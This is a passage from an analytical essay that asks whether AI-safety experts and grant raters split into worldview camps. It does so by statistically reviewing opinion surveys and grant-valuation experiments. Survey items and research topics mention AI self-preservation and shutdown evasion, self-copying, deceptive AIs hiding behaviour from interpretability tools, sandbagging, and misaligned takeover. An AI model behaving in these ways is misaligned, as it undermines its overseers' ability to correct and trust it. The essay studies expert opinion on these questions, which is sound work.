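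The 2026 security incidents show how one event can bear on both questions. Calvin complains that Anthropic, in a letter it later walked back, told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. A rater who accepts that description should think less of the company's security team but not change his probability that prosaic methods scale. A rater who thinks the models' own reasoning was at fault should lower that probability, and with it his rating of every team that relies on similar training. The two may have agreed about scaling before the incidents, but they would disagree about it afterwards.

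## Whether experts' beliefs about AI risk fall into clusters

Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into camps. People who enjoy hot weather also tend to holiday in the south and dislike snow, but most people have mild opinions about the weather, and there is no gap between those who love heat and those who hate it. Experts fall into separate camps only if few of them hold views in between. If their views form a continuous range, a funder who sorts them into two camps will draw the line at an arbitrary point.

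The mean and standard deviation of experts' answers can't show whether their beliefs fall into clusters. Suppose experts rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. If half answer 2 and half answer 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.0. If 40% answer 3, 20% each answer 2 and 4, and 10% each answer 1 and 5, the mean is again 3 and the standard deviation is 1.1. Only the full distribution of answers shows that the experts form two camps in the first case but not in the second.

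### Linked beliefs among machine-learning researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) argues that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 to 5, and Field looked for pairs of statements whose ratings correlated at 0.25 or more. Respondents who thought that people overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. People with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

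Field sorted the statements into clusters but didn't sort the respondents into groups. The three "tool" statements all express doubt about the risk, and the two "agent" statements both express concern. The same two clusters would appear if opinion ranged smoothly from relaxed to worried, because relaxed people would agree with the first three statements and reject the other two. The statement that future AIs will be tools had a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.07, which is about what either of the invented distributions above would give.

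Field's averages by profession show a clearer difference between people:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
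| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers were much less worried than the others about overstating the risk and much less confident that an off switch would work. But they were only slightly more likely to expect self-preservation drives, which are central to the "agent" perspective. So even the difference between professions doesn't follow the two worldviews very closely.

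Only 9.3% of the sample in Field's survey were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The reported percentages fit 86 answers to the question about careers, including eight from safety researchers. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people's answers. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about splits among the people who usually rate AI safety grants.

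Some of the difference may also come from knowledge. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they read the arguments, or they may not have read them because they find the subject far-fetched.

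### Differences within the safety field

An older survey provides some evidence of a split among people who work on AI risk. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked at six research groups and funders, including OpenAI, or had recently left OpenAI (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger 2021). Forty-four replied. The first question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The second was how likely the same outcome is because of too little technical safety research. The mean answer to the first question was about 40% and the median was 30%.

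Five respondents said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger also worked. Their answers were far higher than those of the 22 respondents who named another employer.

| Cause of a drastically worse future | MIRI mean | MIRI median | Others' mean | Others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems not doing what was intended | 80% | 70% | 28% | 26% |
| Too little technical safety research | 70% | 80% | 19% | 10% |

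A difference of about 50 points is large, but five people are too few to show what MIRI's staff as a whole thought. The other 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked there too. Bensinger also cautions that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that some knew he considered the risk high.

The individual answers look more like a continuous range than separate clusters. The answers Bensinger quotes to the question about AI systems' behaviour run from 2% to 96%, with no gap wider than 10 points. MIRI's staff were mostly near the top of this range, and the answers across the rest of it came from people who named a different employer or none. Some of the spread arose because respondents read the question differently. One respondent who answered 50% said their answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading, a change more than half as large as the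 difference between MIRI and the others.

The choice of respondents and the format of the question may matter as much. In August 2020, 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including through deliberate misuse, was 10%. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are now historical evidence.

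More recent polls cover narrower disagreements. In July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and a panel of 14 researchers. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes from readers across 15 statements, on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement).

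Readers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, and CaML describes the votes as "two opposing camps". The votes had a standard deviation of 3.1, but an even spread across the scale would give 3.2, so evidence for two camps has to come from the shape of the distribution. CaML also suspects that voters used the word "neglected" differently. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention that non-human suffering gets with its moral importance, and those who disagreed compared it with the attention that most people would give it. Two voters could therefore have the same beliefs about the subject and still vote on opposite sides.

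Wording was a problem for other statements too. One reader told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another reader had to change a vote after learning from a comment what CaML had meant.

The panel disagreed most about whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on x-risks (existential risks). The panel leaned towards s-risks, at +1.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2, while readers leaned towards x-risks by the same amount. This probably reflects who was on the panel. Howie Lempel pointed out in a comment that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two others focused on suffering. A critic of a February 2026 poll, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, similarly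 objected that the organizers had invited people from one cluster of views.

One of CaML's statements, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, bears directly on the value of interpretability. Of the readers who voted, 84% agreed with it, so this belief didn't divide them into two equal camps. The panel was close to neutral on average, at +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought that hiding would be a problem only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI great influence over training. A funder who asked only the panel would have found much less agreement that the tools will fail.

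### Disagreement that survives discussion

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament with specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments, neither group had moved the other much. If experts disagreed about AI risk mainly because they had answered carelessly or misunderstood each other, such long discussions should have brought them closer together.

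The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the tournament, ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants, all of whom were domain experts. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

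| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

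The sceptics' arguments don't account for all of the small movement among the concerned participants. Six of them lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for the remaining gap, since the two groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Rater noise isn't either, because participants would probably have corrected a careless first answer during dozens of hours of work on the same question.

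The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair, with one member from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

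Despite the small effect, near-term evidence could still change some people's forecasts. For at least half of each group, some question was 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might expect to lower his forecast to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and to raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The same event may not change a sceptic's forecast. The concerned group's best cruxes mostly dealt with alignment research, while the sceptics' dealt with lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

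Good shared cruxes are also rare for a mathematical reason. If an expert's forecasts are consistent, the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts equals their present one. Suppose two people give an event the same chance of happening, and the more concerned one would still have the higher forecast whether or not it happened. The gap between their forecasts might then widen or narrow, but its expected size would be the same as today. For the expected gap to shrink, they would have to disagree about how likely the event is.

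Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of worldviews that extend beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Someone who distrusts such arguments has reason to doubt both catastrophic forecasts and any agenda whose value depends on a long theoretical argument, so this distrust could affect their ratings of many organizations.

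The project can't show whether experts in general form two camps, because its organizers deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics were mostly generalists and the concerned participants were all specialists, so the effects of training, selection and worldview are hard to separate. Members of each group also disagreed with one another about how likely disasters are and which ones to expect.

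Participants may also defer to their peers, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat such a change as a sign of new information than to simply conform.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) provides a later and broader sample, with forecasts about AI progress in general from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each account for about half of the total variation in these forecasts. Uncertainty within an individual is different from rater noise, because an expert who thinks AI could use anywhere from 4% to 12% of US electricity in 2030 may give the same range every month.

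The other half could come from camps, but the most obvious labels don't identify them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and few between experts and superforecasters. In the 2023 project, sceptics and concerned participants agreed that AI would surpass humans at most work by 2100 but disagreed about whether this would end in catastrophe. Beliefs about progress may therefore predict beliefs about danger poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue the panel through 2028 and to look for schools of thought among the experts.

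### Facts, forecasts and values

A funder also needs to know how much of the disagreement is about facts and how much about values. In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong sort disagreements about AI into five types. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with researchers and other public figures. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker.

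The models searched for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain if the speakers settled all their others. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Roman Yampolskiy disagrees, and thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. If they agreed about whether safety measures can keep pace, four of their other disagreements would disappear. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they don't differ in values on this point.

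| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: how one thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a word means | about 5% | about 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Claims about present facts make up a large share of what speakers say but a much smaller share of what they dispute. These findings support the idea that cruxes about how AI will develop matter more than differences in values. Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a completely different method.

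The share of disagreements attributed to values could be too low, because people often don't state their values. Koçak and colleagues report that 42.5% of evaluative premises were implicit, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. But the method can find disputes about values, which made up about a third of disagreements in arguments about AI companions and human relationships. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check tested the extraction rather than the classification of disagreements.

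The podcast study doesn't establish two camps either, because it sorted conclusions into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic before comparing them. Only 16 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were neutral, but this doesn't show that few experts hold intermediate views, since experts who put the risk at 10% and at 90% could both sound pessimistic on a podcast. Some guests drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. The optimistic and pessimistic conclusions also each relied on more than 30 different causal stories. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers.

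A larger study also found that experts' concerns were spread widely, without one or two dominant blocs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks in three rounds, and 79% of them completed all three. When asked for the three risks that concerned them most over five years, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%.

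The experts broadly agreed about the middle of the severity range but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Saeri and colleagues suggest that disagreement was larger for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment, than for risks like cybercrime. This is a problem for funders of AI safety, who are mostly trying to prevent the kind of event that experts disagree about most.

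Saeri and colleagues also distinguish empirical disagreement, about what is the case, from normative disagreement, about what ought to be. They consider disputes about who is vulnerable to a risk largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle settle them, and disputes about who is responsible largely normative. For example, experts might agree on how a supplier of computing power contributed to an accident and still disagree about whether to hold it liable. The same distinction could matter for ratings of policy work, where one expert might doubt that a liability law would pass and another might think it unjust.

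This distinction is a reasoned interpretation rather than a measured result, since the experts didn't have to say whether evidence would change their ratings. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of sets of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The published results are averages and levels of consensus, which don't show whether low consensus comes from separate groups or from a smooth spread of ratings. The data are public, so other researchers could check.

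### From beliefs to ratings

None of these studies asked the same experts both what they believe about AI risk and how they rate particular organizations. CaML came closest by asking whether work on s-risks or x-risks is more important at the margin. But two experts who prefer s-risk work might still rank the organizations doing it in opposite orders.

A large difference in beliefs may also leave rankings unchanged. Suppose one rater puts the risk of catastrophe at 80%, the average for MIRI in 2021, and another puts it at 28%, the average for the other named employers. Both think that one organization would remove 1% of whatever risk there is and that another would remove 0.5%. The pessimist then expects the organizations to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, and the optimist expects 0.28 and 0.14. The pessimist values both organizations almost three times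 as highly, but the two raters agree about which is better. In a table of ratings, this difference would look like leniency rather than a camp-by-item effect.

Their rankings would diverge if they also disagreed about which organization removes more of the risk. Different beliefs about whether prosaic methods scale could cause that disagreement, but experts could disagree about the overall size of the risk and still rank the organizations the same way. The surveys mostly measure how worried people are, which is easier to ask about than the value of an agenda.

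The widest split in this evidence may also be rare on grant panels. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% is less likely to become an adviser on AI safety grants than someone who puts it at 20%. If most of a funder's evaluators come from the concerned side, the differences that matter are those among concerned people, and there is much less evidence on these. Larger samples are possible, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports data from about 125 alignment researchers. But testing whether their beliefs predict how they would spend money would require asking them to rate the same set of organizations.

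## What ratings of AI safety grants and research areas show

Nobody has run that test, but four datasets cover parts of it. Six researchers valued the same nine grants, 50 blog readers judged how much of one kind of help was worth a given amount of another, 53 experts scored technical research areas, and 59 leaders in the field said which risks deserve more resources. All four datasets started from individual judgements, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 allocations also depended on how each track was set up.

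### One person, two methods, different answers

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers, whom he expected to influence several million dollars of grants, to estimate the relative value of different projects. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, he then asked six people to estimate how much good each of nine grants had done compared with the others, four years after Open Philanthropy made them. They counted only the good that would not have happened without the grant. The grants included $100,000 for Stanford research on machine-learning security, $429,770 for Oxford research on the global politics of AI, and $1,145,000 for AI safety research at UC Berkeley.

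Five of the six participants used two methods, which together took them about 20 to 40 minutes. In one, an app showed them pairs of grants, and they entered how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the other, they used a tree that grouped the grants into categories such as prosaic alignment and AI governance. They compared each grant with a reference grant from its category, then compared the categories with one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Both methods produced a 90% interval for each grant, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

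A participant's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases (42%). If the two methods had differed only by chance errors of the size the intervals implied, this would have happened in about 2% of cases. One participant's intervals did not overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for only one. Non-overlap was most common for the Stanford grant, occurring for four of the five participants.

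That looks like a lot of rater noise, but the two methods differ too much to count as a clean re-test. One participant's answers in the app show why. He judged the Oxford grant to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as a grant to Ought, a research organization. But he also judged the Oxford grant to be 20 to 100 times as valuable as a grant to AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and the AI Impacts grant to be 50 to 200 times as valuable as the one to Ought. Multiplying the last two ranges gives roughly 1,500 to 13,000, which doesn't overlap his direct answer.

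This participant also compared all three grants with a fellowship programme. In every set of three from these four grants, his direct answer was lower than the value calculated from the chain. Random error would make direct answers too high about as often as too low, so he seems to have avoided very large ratios. The tree produces most comparisons by multiplying several smaller ratios, so it could give a wider spread of values than the app even if his opinions didn't change.

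The tree may also reflect worldview more strongly than the app. The grants to Ought and Stanford were both in its prosaic alignment category, so a rater who thought little of prosaic alignment would give the category a low value, which would lower the value of both grants. In the app, the same rater might look at what each team had produced and never think about the category. The two methods would then give different results because the rater applied a real belief only when using the tree.

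The app's output was also flawed because Sempere combined its comparisons with a geometric mean, which doesn't work when some values are negative, and some participants thought that certain grants had done harm. In the overlap test, participants could fail after a small change of mind if their ranges were narrow, or pass after a large one if their ranges were wide. Sempere considers the ranges too narrow, and he hadn't made clear whether participants should estimate a grant's actual value, which is very uncertain, or its expected value, which calls for a narrower range.

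The experiment shows that a person's valuation of a grant can depend heavily on how they are asked for it. It is still unknown how much the valuation would change if the same person answered the same question again. The dependence on method is itself a problem for funders, because two evaluators who use different methods may disagree even if they share every belief about AI.

### Agreement after an hour's discussion

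After seeing their own results side by side, five participants made a first best guess by dividing 100 points of value among the grants. One gave 71 points to the Oxford grant and 21 to a scholarship grant for two researchers, leaving about 8 for the other seven grants. About a month later, the group talked for an hour, though one participant only read the notes. All six then gave new estimates, which Sempere describes as mostly in agreement.

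Their final intervals for the Oxford grant, on a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100, were:

| Low end | High end |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 48 | 90 |
| −16 | 54 |
| 41 | 124 |
| 23 | 233 |
| 20 | 180 |

All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54. The range from 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap almost any positive answer, so it adds little evidence of agreement. The participant who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who answered 48 to 90 was fairly sure that it provided about half of the total value or more. The midpoints of those ranges are 19 and 69, so these two participants would have looked far apart if a funder had asked them for single scores.

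The first and final guesses are hard to compare because participants gave means before the discussion and medians after it. These can differ greatly when an estimate is very uncertain. For example, if the range from 0.1 to 1,000 describes a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could vary by large factors, the median is 10 and the mean is about 500. A participant could therefore have lowered their figure fiftyfold without changing their mind. Some of the final data also look wrong. One participant's range for the fellowship programme is 250 to 320, but their median is 35.

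Sempere treats convergence as a weak but positive sign of accuracy, but recognizes that social pressure could also have caused it. In mock NIH panels, discussion similarly raised agreement within each panel, but the panels did not move closer to each other. A second group of valuers could have tested whether the same was true here, as Sempere suggests. He also sent participants a briefing that included some of his own opinions of the grants before anyone gave an estimate. Some said they paid those opinions little attention, but others found them useful, so his opinions may account for part of the agreement.

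The experiment provides almost no evidence about worldview. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and he didn't record their beliefs about how hard alignment is or how soon advanced AI will arrive. The raters broadly agreed that several grants were close to worthless, but they disagreed about how negative a grant's value could be. That disagreement could reflect different worldviews or different readings of the instructions.

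### Exchange rates between kinds of help

The blogger Scott Alexander collected valuations from a larger group. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare various goods with one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. He received 61 responses and dropped 11, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question. One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. Based on the median answer to that comparison, one researcher was worth $125,000, but individual answers varied widely.

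Alexander tried separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, and giving more weight to people whose experience or judgement he respected. Neither changed the results enough to interest him. This could mean that worldview hardly mattered and that the wide range of answers was mostly noise.

Another analyst found more structure in the same responses after leaving out two questions that many early respondents had not answered. Valuations tended to be correlated within each of three groups: policy work and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. The details depended on the method, but several analyses produced broadly the same pattern.

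Both findings can be true because the first compares two groups of people, while the second compares goods across all respondents. An invented example with four respondents shows how. Values are expressed in numbers of alignment researchers.

| Respondent's background | Think tank | Policy adviser | Technical academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Technical | 20 | 10 | 2 |
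| Technical | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In this example, people with policy and technical backgrounds give the same average values, so splitting them by background shows no difference. But the people who value the think tank highly also value the policy adviser highly and the academic less. The four people form two camps, each with one member from each background. Professional background is therefore a poor substitute for questions about beliefs. A technical researcher may favour policy because he has seen how hard the technical problem is.

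The groups of related goods are evidence against pure noise, because if respondents had entered random numbers, their answers about think tanks would not predict their answers about policy. But like the clusters of statements in Field's survey, the groups aren't strong evidence of camps, since similar questions get similar answers even when opinion varies smoothly. The groups also can't be explained by the shared unit, the value of an extra alignment researcher. Respondents who think a researcher is worth little will give high values to everything else, which makes all goods rise and fall together, much as leniency does, rather than separating policy, outreach and technical work.

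Unclear questions probably account for some of the spread. In the survey's results, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, 13 technical academics or 32.5 good explanatory videos. One reader thought this was absurdly low, since the US can make binding rules for the leading AI companies. Another replied that the five points were so badly defined that any clarification could change his estimate drastically. The survey did define them, as a shift in the centre of the distribution of possible policies from the 50th percentile of outcomes to the 55th, but the value of that shift depends on how different a respondent thinks those two outcomes are. After reading the definition, the second reader said he would probably still take the videos, because he saw little difference between policies that close together.

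The unit of measurement was also uncertain. A reader involved with MATS thought that the best and worst researchers who fit the survey's description of "exceptional" might differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000. Respondents who agreed about everything else could give very different exchange rates if they imagined different researchers. If each respondent would imagine the same researcher again a month later, this variation is neither rater noise nor worldview disagreement. Alexander recommends using his results only as a very rough starting point.

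### Research areas that split the experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 53 experts for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Respondents chose categories in which they had expertise and rated the research areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

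The survey listed 105 areas, but 29 received too few ratings to analyse. Of the other 76, only 14 had ten or more ratings of importance. The top-ranked area, forecasting how new abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three people.

O'Brien and colleagues list five areas where experts agreed especially strongly, all concerned with evaluation, monitoring or detection. One is research on finding hidden abilities in models, including those a model conceals by underperforming in tests. Its importance ratings had a variance of 0.38. At the other extreme, ratings for building verifiable and robust AI architectures had a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. This agenda aims to build systems that developers can mathematically prove are safe, for example by having an AI plan with a model of the world that people can check.

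If respondents spread evenly over the five possible answers, the variance would be 2, so a higher variance suggests that answers clustered at the ends of the scale. With so few ratings, one can also use the mean and variance to work out which combinations of answers are possible.

| Area and question | Raters | Variance | Number answering 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable architectures, importance | 12 | 2.63 | 7, 2, 0, 1, 2 or 8, 0, 0, 3, 1 |
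| Verifiable architectures, tractability | 12 | 2.97 | 5, 1, 2, 1, 3 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, importance | 7 | 2.95 | 3, 1, 0, 2, 1 or 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 |
| Datacenter security, importance | 7 | 2.14 | 4, 2, 0, 0, 1 or 5, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Validating interpretability methods, importance | 8 | 0.55 | 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Finding hidden abilities, importance | 16 | 0.38 | 7, 8, 1, 0, 0 |

Nobody gave verifiable architectures a neutral 3 for importance. Of the 12 people who rated the area, either nine agreed that the work was important and three disagreed, or eight agreed and four disagreed. This split could reflect two camps of unequal size, but it could also be noise. If 12 people chose their answers at random, the variance would reach 2.63 about one time in eight, and this area stands out partly because it had the highest combined variance on a long list. Each person rated the area only once,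 so the survey doesn't show whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

A single dissenting rater can produce a high variance. Datacenter security had a variance of 2.14, higher than evenly spread answers would give, but six of its seven raters may have agreed that the work was important while one strongly disagreed. Four of the ten areas with the greatest disagreement concern hardware or infrastructure, and each of the four had seven raters for importance. Mostly the same people probably rated all four, so one or two sceptics could have put several areas on the list.

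Respondents disagreed about the importance of one part of interpretability research but mostly agreed about another, a difference that a single question about interpretability would not have shown. In feature and circuit analysis, researchers try to identify the components inside a network and how they work together. Two or three of the seven people who rated it disagreed that solving its problems would greatly reduce harm, and none were neutral. Seven of the eight who rated the validation of interpretability methods agreed that it was important, and the eighth was neutral.

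The wording also helps to rule out doubts about tractability as the reason for low importance scores. Raters judged importance on the assumption that researchers had solved the area's core problems, so someone who thought circuit analysis was hopeless could still have given it a 5 for importance and a 1 for tractability. Those who gave it a low score for importance apparently doubted that success would help much. Their worldview may explain this, for instance if they expect serious harm to come mainly from people misusing AI, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents why they gave their scores.

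High scores partly explain low variance. On a scale that ends at 5, ratings that average 4.57 can't have a variance much above 1.5 in a large group, whereas ratings that average 3.92 could reach about 3.2. The areas with strong agreement all had high average ratings, so part of their agreement was unavoidable. O'Brien and colleagues also seem to have left areas with very few ratings off that list, since the top-ranked area, with three perfect scores, would otherwise be on it.

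Because respondents chose which areas to rate, the survey is a weak test of whether researchers divide into camps. A researcher who thinks formal proofs will never apply to large neural networks has probably specialized in something else and would not have rated verifiable architectures. This removes critics from the sample and makes agreement look stronger. Different people also rated different areas, so evaluations may have a higher average than formal verification partly because of who rated each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might favour their own fields, but the published results can't show by how much.

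### Timelines and misaligned AI

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is the only one of the four datasets that reports a link between a belief about AI and a view on how to spend resources. Its 59 respondents were attending a small summit on existential risk. They estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems at the current margin, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

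| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| Improving the long-term future beyond mere survival | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The negative score for misaligned AI is surprising in a group whose median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but at −0.14 it is close to zero. With 59 respondents, that is a net total of about −8 points, the result if eight people chose "less" and everyone else chose "about the same".

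The average also combined two groups that leaned in opposite directions. Respondents who put a 50% chance on such AI arriving by 2032 or earlier tended to want more resources for misaligned AI. Those who gave later dates tended to want fewer, and their preference was stronger. If one half of a group averages +0.2 and the other half −0.48, the overall mean is −0.14. A funder who used only that mean would cut the budget slightly, although one half wants an increase and the other wants a larger cut.

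One would expect this pattern if timelines were a crux. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years may see misalignment as the most urgent danger, while someone who expects more time may think researchers will solve it and worry instead about how people will use the technology. But the overall level of worry may explain part of the difference, because people with early dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, although the correlation was only −0.25. They may also have wanted more resources for everything, which would be closer to leniency than to a dispute about misalignment. Comparing the two groups' scores for the other problems would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published summary compares them only on misaligned AI.

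The respondents gave their timelines and priorities in the same questionnaire, so it is unclear which influenced the other. Dividing respondents at 2032 also makes a continuous range of dates look like two distinct groups. Because the median date was 2033, many respondents with nearly the same timeline may have been placed in different groups.

### Who attended and how they read the question

One critic argued that the organizers had selected people who already shared a cluster of views, given them influential memos urging more attention to human takeovers, and asked for their priorities. He estimated that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He thought that presenting the results as the views of leaders in the field would therefore mostly amplify ideas already popular with the organizers.

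The survey's author accepted that the memos could have had an effect, but a smaller one than the critic suggested. The organizers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and attendees strongly supported those about the risks of AI that does what its owners want. The author also thought many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Many would have considered these questions long before the event.

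That reply weakens the objection about the memos more than the one about invitations. Another commenter listed five groups that also care about existential risk but don't belong to the cluster, including people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The missing critics might have formed additional camps, which the survey couldn't detect. The averages also depend on who was invited, since ten more campaigners for a pause could easily have changed a mean of −0.14 to a positive number.

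People who think advanced AI is many decades away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, and the latest date anyone gave was 2045. This selection narrows the range of timelines, which usually weakens their correlation with other views, so timelines might predict priorities more strongly in a broader group. The relationship might also be different in that group, because people who expect advanced AI after 2045 may reject the idea of existential risk from AI.

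The critic also objected to the phrase "at the current margin". Some respondents may have wanted the whole field to grow and answered "more" for every problem. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one problem means less for another. They might then choose "less" for misaligned AI just because it already receives a large share. One respondent said that all the problems deserved much more support and that his answers mainly reflected which were most neglected.

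Two people could therefore agree on the ideal budget and still give opposite answers if one thought work on misaligned AI currently received 30% of the money and the other thought 60%. This ambiguity makes the average hard to interpret. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference between people with shorter and longer timelines, because it would produce that difference only if those with longer timelines were more likely to assume a fixed budget or thought this work already received more money. The survey doesn't rule this out, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

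### Tests that none of these datasets allows

| Dataset | Did people rate the same items? | Did they repeat the same task? | Did they report beliefs about AI? |
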